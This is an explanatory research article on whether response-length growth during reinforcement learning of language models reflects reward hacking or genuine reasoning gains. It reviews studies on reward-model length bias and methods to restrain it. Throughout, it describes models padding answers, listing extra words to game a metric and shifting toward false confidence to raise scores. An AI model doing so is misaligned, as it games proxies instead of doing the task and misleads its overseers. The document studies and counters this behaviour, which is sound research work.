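# Response length growth in reinforcement learning: reward hacking or genuine reasoning gains

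## What could make a model's responses grow longer during training?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions usefully. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model toward the responses that scored well. During this training, the responses often get longer, measured in tokens. Longer responses cost more to produce and take longer to read. They also make the training hard to judge, because the score and the token count rise together and it isn't obvious which explains the other.

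### How reinforcement learning changes a model

At every step a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the software draws one. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, the scorer returns a number (the reward), and the algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that the tokens in a good response become more probable and the tokens in a bad one less so. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds most of the current algorithms on one expression, which for a single token comes to

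Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(token | text so far)

Here π is the probability the model gives the token, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters θ to make that token more likely. The advantage A is how much better the response or token did than the algorithm predicted. A reward of 0.7 gives a positive advantage on a prompt where the model usually gets 0.4, and a negative one where it usually gets 0.9.

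The reward normally scores a whole response rather than its individual parts. Training therefore makes any feature that high-scoring responses share more probable, and length can be one of those features. A response ends when the model produces a special end token, so responses grow longer when training makes that token less probable at the points where they might have stopped.

### Reward models and answer checkers

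In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model, called a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers fit the reward model to those choices. The reward model gives each response a number r, and the predicted probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where the function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Some developers use another AI system's preferences instead of people's. In both cases, the reward model approximates the raters' judgment, so a consistent tendency in that judgment affects the score even if the raters wouldn't defend it.

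Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. If the task is to sum the primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of tests. The program gives no reward for length itself. Anything it doesn't check also has no effect on the reward, so a response that reaches 77 through two cancelling mistakes earns the same 1 as one with sound reasoning.

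### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

The most widely used algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the response's final reward at each token, and uses those predictions to compute a separate advantage for every token. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the direction indicated by the advantage, changing it further does not improve the training objective.

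Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the limit and drops the extra network. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including tokens that had no effect on the answer. If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the rewards on that prompt contribute nothing to the model's update.

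Many runs add a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The training then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model)

and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. The penalty exists because a reward model is most trustworthy on text like the text it learned from, and a model that drifts far enough will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Lambert observes that many reasoning runs now turn the penalty off, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that some recent work omits it. That takes away one brake on drift of every kind, including drift in length.

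### Two lengths in one response

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, the intermediate working, before the final answer. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, puts its chain of thought between two markers and the answer after them. When people cite the lengthening of responses in its precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they mean that its chain of thought grew longer during training.

The chain of thought and the answer need separate token counts because the reward affects them differently. When a reward model scores the answer, padding in the answer can raise the score directly. When a program checks only the result, extra tokens in the chain of thought can raise the reward only by changing the model's answer. Their lengths also affect users differently, since a person may never open the chain of thought but has to read the answer. A combined count can double even while the answer gets shorter.

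### What counts as reward hacking

Developers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they train on a proxy and hope that the two move together. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward, meaning what the developers want. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets an exact threshold, under which reward hacking occurs only when the trained model earns less true reward than the base policy, the model it is compared with.

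That threshold is too strict for length. A model that learns to pad its answers may score much higher without getting better or worse, and most people would still call that hacking. From here on, reward hacking means a gain in the measured reward without a matching gain in the intended goal. Length exploitation means getting that gain by writing more. Neither term implies that the model intends anything. "Matching" is a loose term, and a run whose reward rises a lot while quality rises a little is partly hacked.

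### Four explanations of the growth

In a hypothetical training run, the average reward doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and the average response doubles from 500 tokens to 1,000. Four different things could cause the doubling in length. They would lead to different results if the run were repeated with responses held at 500 tokens and true quality were measured perfectly, though no one has a perfect measure of it.

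The reward model may give longer responses higher scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a bias toward length in both human annotators and reward models that remains after controlling for quality. Lambert suggests that a longer answer can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. In creative writing, according to *Writing-Zero* (2025), reward models may favour text that ends with a lengthy justification or praise of itself. When the reward model favours length, longer responses tend to have positive advantages, and the algorithm makes every token in them more probable. If this bias were the only cause of length growth in the invented run, holding length at 500 tokens would not lower true quality, but the reward would fall back toward 0.3. In some RLHF runs, length accounted for most of the reward gain.

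Alternatively, the extra tokens may help the model reach correct answers. A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, and it can read back what it has written. To add the primes below 20, it can write the partial sums 5, 10, 17 and so on, using each to compute the next, instead of producing 77 in one step. It can also check a result or abandon a bad approach. If responses that do this are correct more often, a checker rewards them more often, and training makes them more common without anyone asking for longer responses. Holding length at 500 tokens should then lower both true quality and reward, at least on problems that need more tokens.

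Longer responses can improve accuracy and still be inefficient. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the growth under RLVR to chains of thought that are needlessly long and raise the chance of a correct answer only marginally. If so, a length limit would lower accuracy only slightly. For Lambert, the link between tokens and performance justifies the expense, and without it the extra length is "just wasted energy".

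A third possible cause is that the loss, the quantity the algorithm minimizes, is divided by response length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives objectives for both PPO and GRPO that include this division. If two wrong responses each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token in the short response gets −0.01 and each token in the long one gets −0.001. The algorithm therefore discourages each token of the long response a tenth as strongly. Among right responses, the division favours short ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) concludes that GRPO rewards brevity when the model is right and length when it is wrong. The effect on average length then depends on the mix of right and wrong responses.

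Not everyone accepts that GRPO has such a leaning. *Cliff* (2026) argues that it lengthens responses when, and only when, the correct ones in a group are already longer than the incorrect ones. The reasoning is easy to reproduce if every token counts equally. Add up the advantages over all the tokens in a group, and with a right-or-wrong reward the total is proportional to

average length of right responses − average length of wrong responses

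so the algorithm amplifies whatever link between length and correctness the model's own samples happen to contain. Part of the disagreement may come down to which formula people mean by the name. Li and colleagues write the GRPO objective without the division by response length. Lambert describes versions that divide by the total number of tokens in the batch, or by a fixed maximum, and those give every token the same weight whatever the length of its response. Two runs can both go by the name GRPO and put different pressure on length.

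If the loss formula alone had lengthened the responses in the invented run, the improvement would have come from something else, such as better methods or fewer mistakes. True quality would be the same at 500 tokens as at 1,000, and the reward would stay near 0.6. This algorithm-induced lengthening is wasteful, but it isn't reward hacking under the definition above, because the extra length did not produce the reward.

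Finally, the way developers evaluate models can favor longer responses. To show that a model has improved, developers usually ask people or another language model to compare its answers with a rival's, rather than relying on the training reward. If that evaluator also prefers long answers, part of the apparent gain is measurement error, and holding length fixed would lower the score without changing true quality. Lambert notes that AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic evaluations of chat models, both correct for length for this reason. An evaluator outside the training loop cannot directly make responses grow, but it can make growth look like progress, and it can select for length indirectly when developers keep whichever version of a model scores best.

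### Why the length curve cannot identify the cause

All four explanations would produce the same plot of the invented run, with one line rising from 500 to 1,000 and another from 0.3 to 0.6. The imaginary repeat with a perfect measure of quality would only separate useful computation from the other three, because it is the only explanation that predicts a loss of true quality at 500 tokens. To tell the other three apart, a researcher also needs to know whether the training reward fell and whether the evaluator's score fell.

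Reward hacking can also shorten responses, so a length curve that does not rise does not rule it out. If the reward checks only the final label, a model can drop its explanation and output the label alone, which *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) classes as reward hacking. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does not take the growth in its own runs as evidence of either useful elaboration or exploitation.

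Several of these explanations can apply to the same run. In the invented run, a third of the 0.3 gain might come from better content and the rest from the reward model's bias toward length, and an evaluator trained on similar preferences might count the whole gain as real. In a reasoning run, the loss formula could lengthen wrong responses while useful checking lengthens right ones. Whether the gain comes from hacking or reasoning may therefore have to be answered separately for each part of it.

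Longer responses can reflect either padding or useful reasoning under both RLHF and RLVR. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model and an answer checker are both simplified substitutes for what developers want, and that a model can exploit the gap in either. A reward can favour length even when it contains no learned preference. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a metric for emotion recognition that counts matches between predicted and correct emotion words. The metric does not penalise synonyms, so a model can raise its score by listing more words, each of which is another chance of a match. A reward model can also be right to favour a longer response, because some questions deserve a fuller answer than the starting model gave. A strict answer checker does not directly reward padding that leaves the answer unchanged, but the loss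 formula can still lengthen responses, and a model may still write a long chain of thought before a right answer that it would have reached without it.

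## How much of the improvement from human-feedback training was only longer answers?

Early RLHF researchers noticed that responses grew longer during training, but mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that about 98% of the reward gain on one widely used dataset came with the increase in length. Their models were small and are now old, but later researchers working on the problem usually start from this result. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still cites it as the clearest earlier example of an apparent improvement in quality that was mostly added length.

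### The training runs

Singhal and colleagues started with versions of Meta's Llama-7B that developers had already fine-tuned to imitate example answers. They trained these models with PPO in three settings, each with its own dataset and reward model. The WebGPT dataset contains people's choices between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums, with the more upvoted answer labeled as preferred. RLCD contains conversations, each with two machine-written replies, one prompted to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

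PPO raised the reward in all three settings. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Two side experiments suggest that the growth in length depended more on the preferences than on the algorithm used to optimize for them. When the team trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores tended to fall with length (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO against that reward did not lengthen the responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without PPO or a separate reward model, lengthened responses in all three settings, for instance to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

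### Comparing answers of the same length

To separate the reward gained by writing longer answers from the rest, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they subtracted the average reward before training from the average reward after it. They then averaged those differences, weighting each bucket by the number of responses it held from both models together. They call the result the non-length reward gain:

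non-length reward gain = Σ (n_b / N) · (average reward after − average reward before, in bucket b)

Here n_b is the number of responses in bucket b and N is the total number of responses. Dividing the result by the overall reward gain gives the share of the gain that remains after matching responses by length.

An invented example has 100 responses from each model and three buckets.

| Length in tokens | Responses before | Average reward before | Responses after | Average reward after | Difference |
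|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100 | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 101–120 | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 121–140 | 10 | 1.0 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The average reward over all responses goes from 0.25 to 0.80, a gain of 0.55. The first bucket holds 70 of the 200 responses, the second 60 and the third 70, so the non-length reward gain is

0.35 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.0 = 0.10

or 18% of the total. The other 0.45 appears because 50 responses' worth of weight moved from the short bucket, where rewards are low, to the long one, where they are high.

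Applied to the real runs, the calculation gave very different answers for the three datasets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share surviving length matching | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The paper's text attributes 70% to 90% of the improvement on WebGPT and RLCD to length. That range is a little loose, since the paper's own figures work out to 98% for WebGPT and 73% for RLCD.

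Longer answers seem to explain less of the improvement on Stack, perhaps because the model had little room to earn reward by writing more. Its responses already averaged 203 tokens before training, and Singhal and colleagues capped them at 256. They suggest this explanation, and add that length may matter less for technical questions. Their experiment can't show how much each factor contributed.

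### How far to trust the 2%

The calculation compares the two models only within length buckets that contain responses from both. On WebGPT and Stack, response lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so the 2% is based on a few unusually long answers from the old model and a few unusually short ones from the new model.

To get more overlap, the team repeated the runs with the KL penalty three times as strong. The share of the reward gain not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. On WebGPT, the average length was 120 tokens instead of 230, and the total reward gain was 0.20 instead of 0.82. The non-length part was 0.03, almost the same small amount as before. So the finding that length dominated on WebGPT holds up, but the exact figure of 2% should carry little weight. Average rewards reported elsewhere in the paper also imply that the total gain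 in the original WebGPT run was 0.70, not 0.82.

The surviving share also depends on how the buckets are weighted. In the invented example, it would be 27% if we weighted them by the old model's responses alone and 9% if we used the new model's alone. Both weightings are valid, but they measure slightly different things, and their results diverge whenever training improves short answers more than long ones or the reverse. Singhal and colleagues report that the real improvements were uneven across buckets, so their figures must have some of this ambiguity.

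A smaller problem is that the buckets match responses by length but not by question, so a long answer to a hard question may be compared with a padded answer to an easy one. Another is that each bucket spans 20 tokens, a third of the average RLCD response before training. If the new model's answers fall toward the upper end of each bucket, the calculation counts the gain from that extra length as a non-length gain, and 27% is too high.

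A larger problem is that these comparisons measure reward, which is only a proxy for answer quality. A gain that survives length matching could come from some other feature that the reward model wrongly scores highly. But a gain that disappears may also have been real, since a longer answer can contain more information, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the question is which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then added several sentences about glass, cups, salt and sand. The correction is a real improvement and most of the rest is padding, but both add to the token count in the same way.

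### A reward for length and nothing else

The second experiment approached the question from the other side. If length explains the improvement, then a reward that measures only length should produce it. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with

R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

where L is a target, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, a response of 78 tokens earns 0.5, one of 156 earns the maximum of 1, and one of 234 falls back to 0.5. The content has no effect on the score.

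They used AlpacaFarm as an outside measure. It prompts OpenAI models to act as 12 simulated annotators choosing between two answers. The table gives the share of 500 test prompts on which those annotators preferred each method's answer to the original model's, with average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
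| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples, no further training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 58% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the first two rows are statistically indistinguishable. For WebGPT, a reward model fitted to nearly 20,000 human comparisons gave no detectable advantage over a formula that ignores the text. The comparison somewhat favors the formula, because the researchers chose its targets by checking which values lengthened responses without letting them run too long.

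The last row of the table suggests that length alone did not determine which answers the annotators preferred. On WebGPT, taking the longest of eight samples from the original model gave answers averaging 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only PPO model, yet the annotators preferred them only 48% of the time. On RLCD, the longest samples averaged 117 tokens and won 52% of the time, while length-only PPO averaged 98 tokens and won 64%.

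The difference probably comes from how the two methods produce longer answers. Picking the longest sample leaves the model unchanged, and that sample may be long because it wandered or repeated itself. PPO changes what the model tends to write. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is largely responsible for the benefit, since repetitive filler would take the model far from its starting distribution and incur a large penalty. Writing something more descriptive would reach the length target with a smaller penalty. The third row fits this account, since without the penalty, length-only PPO produced much longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD and lost most of its advantage.

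A reward for length alone can therefore change more than the length of answers, which weakens the claim that RLHF's improvement was "only" longer answers. This result doesn't show that the reward model helped, because whatever else improved also improved without it.

The simulated annotators could still have a milder preference for length when the longer answer is also coherent. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and therefore give this measure less weight than the others. The Stack results don't show whether the annotators were rewarding length or better answers that happened to be longer, because every method there ended up between 248 and 257 tokens and won between 57% and 59% of comparisons.

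### Restraining length during PPO

If PPO could be made to improve answers without lengthening them, the association between length and reward would matter less. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the training. One was the tripled KL penalty. Another dropped every output more than 24 tokens above a target close to the starting average and put a random output from the same batch in its place. A third added a length term to the reward,

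R′ = R + (1 − length / N) · σ

where N is the target length and σ is a running estimate of how much rewards vary. The fourth rescaled rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, a common way to stabilize training that has no explicit connection to length.

Every run that trained successfully still ended with longer responses than it started with, and with a lower reward than ordinary PPO. Several runs failed altogether. The length term stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack, and omitting long outputs did the same on Stack and RLCD. The team sees these failures as further evidence of how much PPO relied on length. Poor tuning could also have caused them, although several variants of the length term failed in the same way.

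The clearest case of length exploitation is in the WebGPT runs. The original model's answers averaged 100 tokens. Ordinary PPO raised that to 230, while PPO with rescaled rewards raised it only to 128. Simulated annotators preferred the rescaled version's answers to ordinary PPO's 49% of the time, essentially a tie, and preferred the original model's answers to ordinary PPO's 42% of the time. About 100 of the 130 tokens that ordinary PPO added therefore raised the reward without making the answers detectably better to those annotators.

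On RLCD the restrained models lost more often, winning between 41% and 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Shorter answers may have hurt them, but length can't be the whole explanation. The model with the stronger KL penalty averaged 97 tokens, slightly more than ordinary PPO's 94, yet it had learned less and lost by about as much as the others. The model trained with the length term matched the KL model's average reward of 5.20 with answers averaging only 72 tokens.

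When the team repeated the bucket analysis on these restrained runs, length still accounted for a similarly large share of the improvement. They concluded that the problem came more from the reward model than from PPO, so they next tried changing the reward model's preference data.

### Newer models and reward models

There are good reasons to doubt that the 2023 percentages still apply. The policy had seven billion parameters, training ran for 150 to 200 steps, and the WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate, but that is a modest increase in scale.

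Responses still grow longer during human-feedback training. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open-weight model, NVIDIA describes length increasing rapidly during RLHF until the developers added a bonus for shorter responses. The growth also persists with Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), one of the strongest open reward models, whose makers tried to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of it and two other reward models on school maths problems. The oldest of the five gave wordy answers higher scores, while several of the newer ones gave them lower scores. Yet when Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on chat prompts with the Skywork reward model and ordinary GRPO, the responses roughly doubled in length. A reward model can evidently penalize wordiness in one kind of task and still encourage it in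 another.

Neither these works nor the other recent studies discussed below compute the non-length reward gain, so there is no current figure to compare with 2%, 53% and 27%. They instead provide an indirect test by training one model with some restraint on length and another without it, then comparing the results.

Li and colleagues multiply each response's reward by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer relative to others for the same prompt. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, leave the reward unchanged. They compute each response's advantage from its quality score, then add a small bonus to above-average responses that are shorter than the other above-average ones. Both teams used the same Skywork reward model. The table gives benchmark scores, with average length in tokens in brackets.

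| Model and test | Before | Ordinary RL | RL with length restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Li and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Weng and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, three tests | 20.5 (3,792) | 32.0 (4,207) | 32.3 (2,845) |
| Weng and colleagues: GLM-4.7-Flash, three tests | 43.0 (6,571) | 60.3 (7,199) | 60.0 (4,904) |

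In all four rows, the restrained model keeps essentially all of the gain. Li and colleagues' larger model gained more than 15 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts scored by a judge model, while its answers grew by seven tokens. By contrast, the restrained models in the 2023 PPO experiments always lost some reward and, on Stack and RLCD, some judged quality as well.

The newer studies don't rule out that length still accounts for some of the improvement in ordinary training. Singhal and colleagues examined how much of the gain in a given run came from longer answers, whereas the newer studies test whether a different run could achieve a similar gain without them. A model trained freely may earn much of its score through length, even if a model discouraged from writing longer answers can earn the same score by other means.

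Ordinary GRPO raised the score of Li and colleagues' smaller model by 19 points on Arena-Hard, which they scored without correcting for length. On AlpacaEval, where they used a length-adjusted win rate, the same model fell from 40.1 to 33.9, while the restrained version rose to 44.1. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the freely trained model's extra thousand tokens or so seem to have inflated its Arena-Hard score. The larger model improved on both benchmarks even when trained freely.

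How much of the improvement is lost when length is restrained also depends on the method and its strength. Weng and colleagues tried Li and colleagues' method on Qwen3-4B. It kept only 75% of the gain when it cut length by a third, but 94% at a gentler setting that left responses about 8% shorter than before training. One possible reason for the smaller loss in the original study is that Li and colleagues mainly prevented growth, whereas the harsher setting cut responses well below their starting length. Weng and colleagues also count the chain of thought along with the answer, so we can't tell from their totals how much the length of the answers changed.

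The gains in those last two rows depend on which test is used. Two of the three tests rely on GPT-4.1 as a judge. The third, IFBench, checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, and ordinary training lowered both models' scores on it, from 29.2 to 26.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 53.0 to 40.1 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Replacing the reward model with a language model's judgments instead raised Qwen3-4B's score to about 33. So training with the Skywork reward model produced gains beyond length on the tests judged by GPT-4.1 but made both models worse at following the explicit instructions in IFBench, and matching length would not have revealed this.

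Longer answers can also be better. *GIFT* (2025) compared a new training method with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models, after dividing the learned reward by the square root of the response length to offset the reward's bias toward longer responses. The new method's 7B model averaged 4,291 tokens per response, against 2,203 for GRPO, and still had a higher length-adjusted win rate, 48.8% against 35.3%. The 32B model showed the same pattern with a smaller gap in length.

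Shortening answers can also reduce factual accuracy in ways that a general chat score would miss. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and the Skywork reward model, then repeated the training with penalties on each token. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, which requires short factual answers in the model's own words, dropped from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. RLHF without the penalty had changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty was responsible.

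The missing facts may not have been in those 34 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues argue that, partly because hedging takes words, penalizing length pushed the model toward sounding certain, another feature that the reward model scores highly. If so, a length penalty changes the training goal as well as the length of the answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. A drop in quality after training may come from the new goal rather than from the shorter answers.

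## Why do reward models favour long answers, and what happens when that preference is removed?

A length penalty counteracts the reward model's preference for long answers without removing it. Developers can also try to remove the preference itself, which requires finding out where it comes from. The preference labels in the training data favour long answers only slightly, although they are the obvious place to look.

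### From a slight imbalance to a strong preference

Singhal and colleagues found that always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of the labels in the WebGPT dataset, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD, compared with 50% for guessing. They then sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between the reward model's scores and the answers' lengths. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

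Part of this jump follows from how reward models learn. Suppose a reward model could detect which of two answers was longer and nothing else. On WebGPT's labels, its training loss would be lowest if it scored the longer answer higher by

ln(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 0.23

because σ(0.23) is 0.557, the share of comparisons in which the longer answer won. The gap is small, but the longer answer gets the higher score every time. Raters who chose the shorter answer in 44% of comparisons would end up with a reward model that never does.

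A reward model also learns features other than length, so it sometimes scores a shorter answer higher. The WebGPT model had learned few of these features. It picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, about 6 points better than the rule of always picking the longer answer, compared with margins of 10 points on Stack and 17 on RLCD. That may be why WebGPT had the strongest correlation between reward and length despite having the smallest length imbalance. This doesn't explain RLCD, where the reward model beat the length rule by the most but its scores still correlated with length at 0.67.

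Reinforcement learning can then magnify the gap. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so if nothing else separates the responses in a group, a gap of 0.23 counts as much as a gap of 2.

Singhal and colleagues also trained each reward model for five passes over the data and recorded, from the second pass on, how much higher it scored the preferred answer than the rejected one in each pair. For most pairs the average difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the model confidently favoured one answer, it was usually the longer one if the model agreed with the label, and nearly always the longer one if it disagreed.

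The team suspected that a small set of easy examples, in which the longer answer wins, dominates training. Their test gave this idea mixed support. When they trained only on low-confidence examples, roughly half the data, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Accuracy fell on all three datasets.

None of this shows how far reward models depart from what people want, because longer answers usually differ in content too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers, then compared the majority choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as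 judges.

The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between choices and the exaggerated feature was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so people mildly disliked the features that the reward model favoured. These averages don't give the correlations for length alone.

A reward model can have a stronger preference than its training data shows and still be right. When only one of two answers in the training data was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but most people chose it too, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases. Differences in content probably hid part of the annotators' preference for lists in the training data. The same could be true of length, so the gap between 55.7% agreement and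 a correlation of 0.72 may overstate the reward model's error by an unknown amount.

### Balancing the training data

Removing the preference tests whether the gains from human-feedback training depend on longer answers. If a model trained on the corrected reward writes shorter answers that are just as good, the extra length was unnecessary. If the answers get worse, either the length was useful or the correction removed something besides the length preference.

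Singhal and colleagues first balanced the preference data by length. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded examples until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs and ran PPO again. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which simulated annotators preferred the result to ordinary PPO.

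| Reward model's data | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Tokens after PPO | Preferred to ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| WebGPT, balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| Stack, original | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| Stack, balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| RLCD, original | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | – |
| RLCD, balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |

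On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length and left a reward model barely better than guessing. The original model had probably learned little apart from length, as its narrow margin over the length rule suggested. Lost data is unlikely to be the main reason, because balancing discarded only about 11% of the pairs if the imbalance was similar at every length difference.

The results on Stack are the clearest evidence that the extra length was unnecessary. After balancing, PPO produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the original model's 203, and annotators preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers of 257 tokens. The reward model still picked the preferred answer 61.9% of the time without using length, so PPO could learn other features from it.

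Balancing the RLCD dataset for length stopped its labels from favouring longer replies, but the reward model's scores still favoured them. One possible reason is that a language model wrote the preferred replies after being prompted to be helpful. The features typical of such replies, like an extra suggestion, may also make them longer, and balancing the lengths wouldn't remove those features.

Another change to the data weakened the correlation between score and length by less, but didn't reduce accuracy. The team added examples that paired an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt, so that relevance decided the label. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets. On WebGPT, PPO's answers then shrank from 230 tokens to 139 and roughly tied with ordinary PPO's, winning 49% of comparisons. On RLCD, they won only 44% and grew from 94 tokens to 112,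 so a weaker correlation evidently doesn't guarantee shorter answers.

### Giving length its own score

Developers can also give the reward model a separate component for length and discard it before reinforcement learning, instead of changing the data. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried an early version called a product of experts. They trained a main reward model together with a much smaller one, and added noise to the smaller model's input so that it could learn little except length. PPO then used only the main model. With one base model, the reward's correlation with length fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. With another, answers shrank from 689 tokens to 586, and the new method won 57% of human comparisons with ordinary PPO, counting ties as half.

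Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put both components inside one reward model. A reward model normally ends in a single layer, or head, that turns the network's internal features into a score. ODIN has two heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L), and training fits the sum of their scores to people's choices. To make the heads divide the work as intended, the training loss includes the term

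| corr(Q, length) | − corr(L, length)

which reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head is uncorrelated with it. Another term pushes the two heads to rely on different directions in the network's features. Because only the sum has to match people's choices, the length head can account for those that follow length, and the quality head has less reason to. Reinforcement learning uses the quality head alone.

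Chen and colleagues trained their reward model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. That drop in accuracy is small given that people preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

ODIN removed less of the preference for length than its correlation of −0.03 suggests. When people had preferred the longer answer, the ordinary reward model matched their choice 86.8% of the time, and ODIN 82.4%. When people had preferred the shorter one, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. One explanation is that the loss measures the correlation between length and reward across a batch of answers to many prompts. If prompts that call for long answers tend to get lower scores, that correlation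 can be zero even when the reward model favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning depends mainly on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

To test ODIN's corrected reward, Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens before this training, with PPO and with a simpler algorithm under many settings. They plotted GPT-4's judgments of each trained model against the average length of its answers and compared the best score each method reached at a given length. ODIN did better than the ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens up, even when the ordinary model was combined with a length penalty.

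Eight college students also compared the two models' answers to 60 prompts, with the models matched for average length at 230 to 260 tokens. They preferred the ODIN-trained model in all five matchups, by the widest margin at 260. Because the lengths were matched, this is good evidence that the model learns something useful from the quality head, but it can't show how much of the usual growth in length was unnecessary.

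### Fitting the shape of the preference

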